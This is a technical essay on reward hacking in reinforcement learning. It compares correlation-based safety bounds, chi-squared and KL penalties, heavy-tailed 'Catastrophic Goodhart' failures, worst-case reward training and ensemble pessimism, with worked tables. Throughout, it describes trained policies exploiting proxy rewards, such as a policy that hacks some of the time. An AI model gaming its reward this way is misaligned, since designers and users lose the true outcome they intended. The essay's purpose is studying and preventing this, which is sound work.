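Suppose a trained policy has a standardised proxy gain of 0.7 and a χ² of 1. The table gives the lowest possible change in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, under each bound.

| Correlation r | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | −0.85 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Bound of Liu and colleagues | −0.47 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

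The sharper bound is never lower, but the two cross zero together. Each is positive exactly when

x > √((1 − r²)·χ²)

So the older bound is just as strong for determining whether a policy is at least as good as the reference. The sharper bound matters for determining how much improvement a designer can count on, and for training directly against the worst case.

We can picture the proxy, the true reward and the policy's departure from the reference as three arrows. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, and x/√χ² is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the departure. If the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, the true return is certain to rise. With r = 0.8 the angles are 37 and 46 degrees, so the policy meets this condition with about 8 degrees to spare.

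### The smallest correlation that certifies a policy

Neither paper states the following rule, but it follows from either bound by solving the break-even condition for r. A policy with a positive proxy gain is certainly no worse than the reference if the correlation is at least

r_min = √(1 − x²/χ²)

For x = 0.7 and χ² = 1, this is 0.71. The designer can calculate it from rollouts alone, before paying for expert labels, and then ask the experts only whether r is above 0.71.

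The accuracy of r_min depends on the estimate of χ². If a poorly trained discriminator gives an estimate of 1 when the real value is 2, the policy needs a correlation of 0.87. Moving part of the way back to the reference does not lower r_min. For example, running the trained policy in half of all episodes and the reference in the other half halves both the gain and √χ², so r_min stays the same.

For one common procedure the distance requires no discriminator. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that under mild assumptions χ² is then at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy scores for each prompt follow the same bell curve, x is the expected maximum of n draws from it, and r_min follows:

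| Answers per prompt | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible χ² | 0.33 | 1.29 | 7.26 | 31.3 |
| Standardised proxy gain x | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| Smallest certifying correlation | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Picking the better of two answers is safe even with a fairly poor reward model, but picking the best of 64 safely requires a very good one.

Reinforcement learning on language models usually moves the policy much further from the reference, where the guarantee is nearly useless. KL is never larger than ln(1 + χ²), so a policy at a KL distance of 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000. Even if its proxy reward has risen by three standard deviations, r_min is 0.9998. No set of expert labels could establish a correlation that high, so developers who train a policy this far from the reference have to rely on other evidence.

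### Estimating r from expert labels

The correlation has to describe the reference policy's occupancy measure, so the sample should too. One way to draw it is as follows:

1. Run the reference policy for many separate episodes.
2. Take one state and action from each episode, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. At γ = 0.99 the average choice is step 99, about eight hours into an insulin episode.
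3. Have experts score each one on a numerical scale, without seeing the proxy reward.
4. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the experts' scores and the proxy.

Suppose 100 independent labels give a sample correlation of 0.8. Fisher's method turns this into an interval. It converts 0.8 to ½·ln(1.8/0.2) = 1.099, adds and subtracts 1.96/√97 = 0.199, and converts the results back. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

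| Independent labels | 95% interval for r | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.81σ to 0.42σ |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.70σ to 0.51σ |
| 400 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65σ to 0.55σ |

A cautious designer would use the lower end of the interval for the correlation. With 100 labels, this raises λ from 0.60σ to 0.70σ, which has little downside.

Certifying a particular policy can take many more labels than choosing λ. With 100 labels and a sample correlation of 0.8, the interval starts at 0.716, which is just high enough to certify the policy that requires r = 0.714. If the sample correlation were 0.75, the designer would need about 650 labels to raise the lower end of the interval above 0.714.

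These intervals assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed, and the rare exploits described earlier break that assumption. A state that occurs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random draws. When it is absent, the interval is too narrow, because Fisher's method cannot account for states missing from the sample.

Labels can also easily fail to be independent, for example when several come from the same episode. Suppose the 100 labels come from ten episodes, ten from each, and labels from the same episode have a correlation of 0.5. They then carry about as much information as 18 independent labels, by the usual rule for clustered samples, and the interval widens to roughly 0.53 to 0.92. If labels must come from the same episodes, the designer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes instead of single states.

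Mistakes by the experts can raise or lower the estimate of r. Random inconsistency lowers it. If a fifth of the variation in the scores is noise, a real correlation of 0.9 is measured as about 0.8, which leads to a larger λ and keeps the guarantee valid. Mistakes that the proxy shares are worse because they raise the estimate, which can make λ too small. A reward model trained on one group's judgements will reproduce that group's mistakes, so the labels for estimating r should come from different people, ideally with more time or better information.

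### From reward-model error to correlation

When the proxy is a learned reward model, its prediction error also gives a lower bound on the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r ≥ 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 0.36 times the variance, the correlation is at least 0.64.

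Their proof gives something away in its last step. It uses the inequality

r ≥ ((1 − ε)·σ_T² + σ²) / (2·σ_T·σ)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the true reward. The smallest value of the right-hand side, over all possible σ, is √(1 − ε). So an error of 0.36 in fact guarantees r ≥ 0.8, and the formula for the penalty simplifies to λ = σ·√ε, which is 0.6σ here.

The error has to be measured on new samples from the reference policy, since a network can fit its training labels closely and predict badly elsewhere. It also has to be measured against the true reward. A model that predicts hurried raters' scores almost perfectly may still have a large ε, because those scores can differ from the true reward.

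Developers usually train reward models for language on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons don't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, so scores pooled across prompts may correlate poorly with the true reward. This is harmless because the policy cannot choose its prompts. A developer can subtract each prompt's average under the reference policy from both rewards and calculate σ and r from what is left, and the theorem still applies.

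### A real improvement that the bound rejects

The theorem protects against decline but does not promise progress. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any r between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards and yet no policy gets a positive lower bound. At r = 0.5 their construction comes down to three equally common situations:

| | Time under the reference | True reward | Proxy reward |
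|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent chooses B | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent has no choice | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The reference policy tosses a coin between A and B. Always choosing A is better, since it raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy from 0 to 0.33. But x is 0.41 and √χ² is 0.82, so this policy would need a correlation of 0.87 to pass. With the calculated λ, the coin toss scores higher on the penalised objective than always choosing A.

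The bound fails here because the low correlation comes from the proxy undervaluing the situation, which the agent can't affect. The value of r alone doesn't reveal this. A designer who knows which parts of the environment the agent can't control may get a higher r by removing their effect from both rewards, as with prompts.

For any r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a problem in which the bound is positive and maximising it gives the best possible policy under the true reward. A designer can test which kind of problem they face only by training a policy and calculating the bound.

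The largest gain the first bound can guarantee is smaller for a worse proxy, even though the bound divides by r. Because x can never exceed √χ², the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which is 0.15·√χ² at r = 0.3 and 0.63·√χ² at r = 0.9.

### No such guarantee for action penalties

The theorem is about occupancy measures. The impossibility result mentioned at the start rules out a similar guarantee for penalties based on any f-divergence between action distributions, including KL and χ².

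The counterexample behind that result has four states. The true and proxy rewards are both +1 in the first state and both −1 in the second. In state C the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in state D these values are reversed. For r = 0.8, the reference policy spends 45% of its time in each of the first two states and 5% in each of C and D. An agent can move from C to D but can never return. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy makes this move with probability 1% at each decision in C.

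If the trained policy leaves with probability 2%, its time in C drops to 3.3% and its time in D rises to 6.7%, so its proxy return rises by 0.033 and its true return falls by the same amount. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the states visited, is only 0.00013, so an action penalty would need a λ of more than 250 to cancel the proxy gain. Longer horizons require an even larger λ. As γ approaches 1 and the leaving probabilities shrink accordingly, the KL goes to zero while the proxy gain stays at about 0.033, so no fixed λ is large enough for every case.

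An occupancy penalty rules out the same policy. The √χ² divergence between the state occupancies is 0.105, so at the calculated λ of 0.6 the penalty is 0.063, nearly twice the gain.

### Why KL has no matching formula

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward does not determine a safe strength for that penalty, even when the KL divergence is calculated between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues had no theory for choosing the penalty strength λ in their KL experiments, so they searched a wider range of values.

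The trouble is in the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which pairs χ² with the variance of the remainder W. Once a designer knows r, that variance is fixed at 1 − r². The equivalent inequality for KL, due to Donsker and Varadhan, holds for every positive number t:

average of W under the trained policy ≤ (KL + ln E_ref[exp(t·W)]) / t

The expectation of exp(t·W) depends on the whole upper tail of W, so it can be modest for one remainder and infinite for another with the same variance.

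An extra assumption fills the gap. If W is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with some variance s², then ln E_ref[exp(t·W)] is at most t²s²/2. Choosing the best t gives

G ≥ (x − s·√(2·KL)) / r

Mroueh uses the same reasoning to explain why the proxy reward rose in proportion to the square root of KL in earlier experiments. This growth rate is an upper limit that follows from the tails of the reward distribution under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

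In practice, s is hard to estimate. If W is normally distributed, s equals √(1 − r²), and a designer can use λ = σ√(2(1 − r²)) as the multiplier of √KL. But W contains the true reward, so estimating its tail requires labelled samples, and a hundred labels provide very little information about events rarer than one in a hundred. A bounded reward would solve this problem, but most reward models end in a linear layer, as Mroueh notes, so their scores have no upper limit.

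### Catastrophic Goodhart

If the tails are heavy enough, the KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a proxy return as high as you like and a KL distance as close to zero as you like. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

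A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). The bad policy raises the total probability of behaviour with proxy reward above some large t from q to c/t, and keeps relative probabilities the same within that set and outside it. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about c, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/q). With a light tail, ln(1/q) grows at least as fast as t, so the divergence does not vanish. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence per unit of reward gained falls towards zero as t increases.

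Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, raising the probability of rewards above t to t^(−0.8). Working out their example at three thresholds, and adding χ² for comparison, gives:

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, after the change | Average proxy reward | KL | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 600 |
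| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 15,000 |

The reward initially had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.7. By the last row, the policy behaves exactly like the reference in all but about one case in 63,000. Its KL distance from the reference is close to zero, but √χ² has become very large. The χ² bound requires only finite variance, which this distribution has, so using the calculated λ would still rule out every policy in the table.

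If the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference in KL also has nearly the same true return, so all the apparent gain is error. Strictly, this is a failure to improve rather than reward hacking, because the policy's true return has not dropped below the reference's. If the true reward is heavy-tailed as well, KL does not limit how far the true return can rise or fall.

Kwa and colleagues point out that KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness. Switching from actions to occupancies therefore solves a different problem from switching from KL to χ², and the guarantee requires both changes.

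### How likely is it in practice?

Current reward models do not seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavier tail.

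Light-tailed error is not enough to make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen the gold score fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails because answers with large errors tend to be bad.

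Weaker assumptions are not enough to guarantee the result. In one example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all extremely high proxy scores come from mediocre behaviour with a large positive error, so selecting for them brings the average true reward back to 0.

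Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward comes from the outside world. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the paper, lists financial returns, physics simulators in which an exploit can produce values thousands of times larger than normal, and human or machine raters who can be persuaded to record an enormous number.

One commenter on the post objected that an agent has to encounter the extreme rewards in training before it can learn to seek them, and that rewards large enough to matter would stand out as outliers. In reply, the point was conceded for present methods, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult" in the claim about detecting such policies. The remaining worry was that future training methods might reinforce behaviour internally, where nobody would see the outliers. With present methods the outliers should be visible, so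 a designer can look for them by logging the largest proxy rewards, which takes almost no effort. If a handful of episodes account for most of the proxy gain, somebody should read them before training continues.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the cause of the problem, but it can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping also changes the proxy, so σ and r need measuring again.

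The alternative is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order α. It equals KL at α = 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. They prove that at any fixed Rényi distance with α above 1, the proxy gain stays finite for heavy tails whose probability falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive θ and K. Their theorem doesn't cover the Student t-distribution, whose tail is heavier, but the simpler χ² argument does.

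The two penalties also lead to different ideal policies. Under KL, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the sum that normalises those probabilities is infinite, so no ideal policy exists. At order 2, the ideal policy gives no probability to responses whose reward is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it multiplies each response's reference probability by the amount its reward exceeds the threshold, so the probability grows only linearly with reward.

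Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made the tails heavy by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. They used the score from a stronger reward model, the gold score, in place of the true reward. With KL, the gold score stopped rising steadily with the proxy score once the tails were heavy. With higher orders, the two scores tracked each other more closely, including when the heavy tails came from added noise. The experiment supports the theory about tails, but since ordinary reward models look light-tailed, it does not show that KL fails for this reason in normal training. A finite proxy gain also does not ensure a better true return, which still depends on r.

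## Selecting a policy by its worst-case reward

A designer who knows the correlation r only roughly can train a policy at each of several values and keep the best one, but must choose it without using the true reward. Liu and colleagues propose comparing policies by worst-case return, the lowest return a policy could get under any reward that fits the assumed correlation. They train policies to raise this return and then use it to choose among them.

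### Training against the worst reward

The method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. To put these rewards on one scale, Liu and colleagues give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. The worst of them for a particular policy has an exact formula. In the notation used for the bounds (P is the standardised proxy, x the standardised proxy gain, and w the ratio μ_π / μ_ref), it is

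T_worst = r·P − √(1 − r²) · (w − 1 − x·P) / √(χ² − x²)

The second term lowers the reward in places that the policy visits more often than its proxy gain explains, and raises it in places the policy neglects. Averaging T_worst over the policy's own behaviour gives the training objective:

maximise r·x − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − x²)

This is the sharper of the two lower bounds, now used as a training target. Because the worst reward has a formula, the method does not need a second learner to search for it. Training runs as follows:

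1. Collect rollouts of the reference policy, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward.
2. Collect rollouts of the current policy and standardise their proxy rewards.
3. Train the discriminator to estimate w and χ². In a small grid, count visits instead.
4. Estimate x, and estimate x² by multiplying the averages of two independent batches. (Squaring one noisy average gives too large a result on average.)
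5. Update the policy to raise the objective, then return to step 2.

An insulin run took about 37 hours, compared with 7 for the original ORPO, mainly because of the extra discriminator training.

In the same units, ORPO maximises x − √(1 − r²)·√χ². The max-min objective, divided by r, differs in two ways. First, its penalty has the multiplier √(1 − r²)/r, which rises from 0.48 to 9.95 as r falls from 0.9 to 0.1. ORPO's multiplier only a little more than doubles over that range, so the choice of r matters much more for the max-min objective. Second, the max-min penalty leaves out the part of the departure that the proxy gain accounts for, so the penalty is zero for a policy that shifts its time towards each place in exact proportion to P.

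The second difference can lead to odd choices. In the earlier three-state example, where the reference hacks 1% of the time and r is 0.43, the guaranteed and actual gains in true return are as follows, in standard deviations:

| Policy | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 |
| 96% good, 4% hack | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Always good | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The max-min objective scores the policy that sometimes hacks much higher than the policy that never hacks. The worst-case reward function for the policy that never hacks puts the hack state almost 10 standard deviations above average, so the policy loses a lot of reward by avoiding it. Anyone could see that this reward function is absurd, but the objective includes it because it has the right correlation with the proxy.

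### When the reward is a sum of known features

To rule out absurd rewards, Liu and colleagues also test a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features supplied by the designer. In traffic, these might be speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The method searches for the non-negative weights that give the policy the lowest reward while still fitting the correlation. It has to rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated under the reference, and it applies the non-negativity condition to the rescaled weights. The reference must therefore visit enough different situations for the method to tell the features apart.

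| True score (higher is better) | Reference policy | ORPO, better-trained discriminator | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −48,300 | −48,200 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |

The linear variant did better than the general one on both tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it. It also guaranteed an improvement under every weighting of the proxy's features in the set considered, with worst-case gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they switched to the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacks, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the list of features includes those that determine the true reward. They did not try the linear variant on insulin, partly because choosing among the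 simulator's many health indicators takes medical knowledge.

The worst-case weights can also suggest what is wrong with a proxy. The pandemic proxy leaves out political cost. When Liu and colleagues added it for evaluation, its weight in the worst-case reward was 0.95 for the ORPO policy and 0.97 for the linear max-min policy. The weight was zero for two other policies because they never incurred any political cost. A designer could list everything that might matter, including features the proxy omits, compute the worst-case weights, and ask experts about the features with large weights.

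The weights are less reliable as a ranking of features. In the traffic evaluation of the linear policy, the gap between cars received a weight of 0.76 and acceleration 0.07, so Liu and colleagues call the gap the feature most exposed to hacking. But during that policy's training, acceleration had the largest weight and the weight on the gap fell almost to zero, a reversal they do not explain.

### Choosing r by the worst-case return

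To choose r, Liu and colleagues train a max-min policy for each value from 0.1 to 0.9, calculate each policy's worst-case return at the r it was trained with, and keep the policy with the highest return. Their appendix also gives the true scores, so we can check how well the rule works. Each cell below gives the true score, with the worst-case return in brackets. The insulin scores are in thousands.

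| r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 (−34,300) | −18.48 (−74,400) | −169.3 (−318) | 0.13 (−1.34) |
| 0.2 | −1,313 (−28,300) | −16.31 (−60,300) | −150.2 (−304) | 7.79 (−0.72) |
| 0.3 | −750 (−268) | −19.27 (−70,400) | −118.3 (−139) | 7.68 (−0.96) |
| 0.4 | −733 (−314) | −19.21 (−2,030) | −113.5 (−123) | 8.24 (−1.37) |
| 0.5 | −1,034 (−6,168) | −13.75 (−2,580) | −125.1 (−126) | 7.38 (−1.21) |
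| 0.6 | −1,323 (−6,730) | −13.15 (−104) | −95.9 (−85) | 6.65 (−1.22) |
| 0.7 | −1,399 (−38,200) | −11.01 (−63) | −51.7 (−19) | 0.16 (−1.33) |
| 0.8 | −1,359 (−49,400) | −11.20 (−124) | −33.3 (−11) | 1.02 (−2.86) |
| 0.9 | −1,337 (−9,330) | −11.05 (−77) | −48.2 (−1.7) | 0.37 (−5.49) |
| Reference | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

In the traffic task, the rule picks r = 0.3, which achieves 94% of the largest improvement in the column. In the pandemic task, it picks the best policy. In the insulin task, it picks r = 0.9 and gets only 68% of the largest improvement, because the policy at r = 0.8 was much healthier for the patient.

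The tomato result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report using r = 0.4, which has the best true score but only the seventh-best worst-case return. Their stated rule would select r = 0.2, which has a true score of 7.79. The mismatch may arise because these worst-case returns leave out state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, and the policy at r = 0.4 spent the least time in such pairs. That policy would have the highest worst-case return if an unvisited pair could have a reward about 300 standard deviations below average, but they do not say that they chose it this way.

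Even with 0.2 in the tomato grid, the rule picks a policy that beats the reference on all four tasks. Only 13 of the 36 policies in the table beat their reference. The range of r that works can be as narrow as two values, as in traffic, where r = 0.5 already falls below the reference. Picking r at random for each task would have avoided hacking on all four about 1.4% of the time. The worst-case return therefore helps identify which runs have gone wrong.

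Choosing a very small r as a precaution is no safer than using the very large penalties described earlier. The policies at r = 0.1 did worse than the reference on every task, and their insulin score was more than twice as bad as the reference's. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a related failure in reasoning models, where a larger conservatism coefficient in offline training did not reliably make later online training safer.

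### Two problems with the rule

The first problem is that a designer who included the reference policy among the candidates would always deploy it. Every reward in the set averages zero under the reference, so its worst-case return is 0, while all 36 returns in the table are negative. In traffic, insulin and the pandemic, training started from a copy of the reference, with a score of about 0, and lowered the objective it was supposed to raise. Errors in estimating χ² may be the cause. Some of the trained policies did improve on the reference, but none came with a guarantee that it would.

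The second problem is that worst-case returns at different values of r are not on the same scale. A larger r leaves less room for the true reward to differ from the proxy, so the worst case is less severe. For the policy used earlier to compare the two bounds, the worst-case return rises from −0.47 at r = 0.3 to 0.32 at r = 0.9, although the policy's behaviour does not change.

With perfect training, this would make the rule useless. Write J_r(π) for the worst-case return of policy π at correlation r, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies at r₁ and r₂, where r₁ < r₂. Then

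J_r₂(π₂) ≥ J_r₂(π₁) ≥ J_r₁(π₁)

The first step holds because π₂ is the best policy at r₂. The second holds because the best policy never has a negative proxy gain, and for such a policy the worst-case return can only rise with r. The rule would therefore always favour the largest r on the list, just as validating on the proxy always favours the weakest penalty. It worked in these experiments because training was imperfect, and the runs that went badly wrong had very low scores at their own r. The choice of 0.9 over 0.8 for insulin fits this bias, though it could also be chance.

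### Scoring every policy at the same r

One fix is to score all the candidates at the same fixed r, ideally the lower end of the interval that expert labels give. This puts the policies on one scale, but it can't be used to choose r, because with perfect training the highest-scoring policy is the one trained at that r. Scoring at a fixed r can still identify failed training runs.

Liu and colleagues rescored some of their policies in this way. In traffic, the policy trained at 0.3 beat those trained at 0.5 and 0.9 at every scoring value they tried. The results in the tomato grid were less reassuring:

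| Trained at | Scored at 0.1 | Scored at 0.4 | Scored at 0.7 | Scored at 0.9 | Smallest certifying r | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 | 0.91 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 | none | 0.37 |

Scoring with r at 0.1 or 0.4 picks a policy that waters almost nothing, while 0.7 or 0.9 picks the good one. At a low r, the score mostly measures how close a policy is to the reference, and the policy that waters almost nothing is the closest of the four.

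The "smallest certifying r" column gives the r_min defined earlier, with x and χ² calculated from each policy's four scores. This column is not in the paper. Ranking by r_min identifies the good policy without fixing a value of r, and it doesn't favour a policy merely for staying close to the reference. It also shows how weak the evidence is, since even the best policy's improvement is certain only if the correlation is at least 0.91. Four policies on one small grid are a weak test, but a designer can calculate r_min alongside the fixed-r scores with little extra work.

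The same calculation fails in the traffic environment. The policy trained at r = 0.3 scored −2,795 at r = 0.1, −268 at 0.3 and −22 at 0.9, and no single pair of x and χ² can produce all three numbers. One possible cause is the discriminator, which was not needed for the tomato grid. Before using worst-case returns to choose between policies, a designer should estimate them several times with newly trained discriminators and check that the policies' ranking stays the same.

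### A moderate r, or the smallest regret

For designers who know nothing about r, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, because it works on the traffic and tomato tasks. This default fails on their other two benchmark tasks, where the same values lead to policies far below the reference, at about −19 in the pandemic task and −113,500 or worse in the insulin task.

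Their more principled proposal, which they have not tested, is to minimise regret. For each possible r, they compare a policy's worst-case return with the best that any policy could achieve at that r:

regret(π, r) = max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π)

They would then choose the policy whose largest regret over all values of r is smallest. Suppose the candidates are the reference, a cautious policy with x = 0.3 and χ² = 0.1, and the bolder policy from before with x = 0.7 and χ² = 1:

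| | J at r = 0.3 | J at r = 0.6 | J at r = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cautious | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Bold | −0.47 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Liu and colleagues' rule would pick the bold policy because of its score at 0.9. Maximizing the worst-case score over all three values would pick the reference. Minimax regret would pick the cautious policy, which never scores far below the best choice.

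Before the work on reward hacking, Regan and Boutilier (2012) applied minimax regret to uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that maximising the worst-case reward leads to overly conservative policies, whereas a policy has regret only when another policy would have done better under the same reward. They also use regret to decide which questions to ask a person, such as whether the reward for an action in a certain state is above some number. A designer with a small budget for expert labels could do the same. However, their exact method is slow because it solves an optimisation problem with a binary variable for every state-action pair.

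Regret over r still depends on the range of r the designer allows. At r = 1 the worst-case return is the proxy gain, so a policy's regret there is how far its proxy reward falls below the maximum. If an exploit earns very high proxy reward, that regret can outweigh the regret at other values of r and favour policies that hack the proxy. Expert labels would have to set the upper end of the range as well as the lower.

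Liu and colleagues cite *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that minimax regret can give strong guarantees. The paper studies cases such as a mouse that learns to run to the corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. The training method searches for mazes where the mouse has high regret, which are those with the cheese elsewhere, and trains on them. A policy within a small margin of the minimax-regret optimum is guaranteed to be within the same margin of the best policy on any mixture of the mazes. But the method varies the maze and assumes a reliable reward for reaching the cheese, so the guarantee does not carry over to a designer who lacks the true reward.

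### Penalising uncertainty in the reward model

Language-model developers can also be pessimistic by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and lowering the reward for answers whose scores differ between the models. This method uses those differences as evidence instead of the correlation, but the designer still has to decide how pessimistic to be.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining an ensemble are versions of one formula. If the reward for an answer is uncertain, the pessimistic reward is

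r_pess = −τ · ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

where the expectation runs over the models' scores and τ sets the degree of pessimism. A very large τ gives the average score, and a τ near zero gives the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is a third common method.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

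| τ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

Whether this answer looks good or bad depends on τ. At a small τ, the variance version falls far below the lowest score that any model gave.

Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β, the strength of the KL penalty, which leaves one fewer setting to choose. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two settings have different roles. But a developer who raises β to be safer also raises τ, which makes the reward less pessimistic. A developer who sets them separately has to choose two unknown strengths instead of one.

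Other methods also require choosing how pessimistic to be. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty, with a "tunable pessimism coefficient", on answers whose internal features lie far from those of the fine-tuned model's answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several preference-trained models. This avoids a coefficient, but the number of models also affects how pessimistic the estimate is. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below.

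The disagreement is also hard to estimate. According to Hahami and colleagues, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% with five models. The variance is useful only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If they all make the same mistake, which is also a risk with the earlier ensembles, no value of τ helps. A correlation measured against independent expert labels would reflect that mistake, provided it appears in the sample.

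In their language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues tested an ensemble that averaged five reward models of 70 million parameters each, and they used a much larger reward model as the true reward. The ensemble policy scored 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO, whose penalty they had tuned on the true reward. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough, but plain averaging includes no pessimism, so the experiment provides little evidence about pessimistic ensembles. The two approaches can also be combined by using a pessimistic ensemble as the proxy in max-min training.

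Expert labels can help a developer choose τ. The developer can sort labelled answers by how much the reward models disagree and check whether the models' errors are larger where they disagree more. If the errors are twice as large as the disagreement suggests, the variance has been underestimated by a factor of four, and τ should be about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. But these labels, like those used to estimate r, provide no information about exploits that the reference almost never produces.

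## Substitute measurements and stopping rules

A designer can calculate a worst-case return without anyone judging what the policy does. If there is money left, the designer can also measure substitutes for the true reward. These range from expert opinions on the trained policies, which are informative but expensive, to distances from the reference policy, which take little computation but contain no information about quality. Any of them can help the designer choose a penalty strength or decide when to stop, but picking the policy with the highest score on a substitute mildly optimises that substitute.

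Suppose ten training runs are random draws from the same recipe and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling with policies in place of answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) quotes a bound from earlier work showing that this choice shifts the distribution by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for ten runs and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning often moves a policy much further than 1.4 nats. A score that would fail as a training reward may therefore be good enough to choose among ten runs, though less so among a thousand.

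### Expert judgements of the trained policies

The expert labels used to estimate r describe the reference policy's behaviour, so they say little about policies that behave differently. Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that makes the problem visible:

ε(s) = (1/s) · ln E_ref[exp(s · (true reward − proxy reward)²)]

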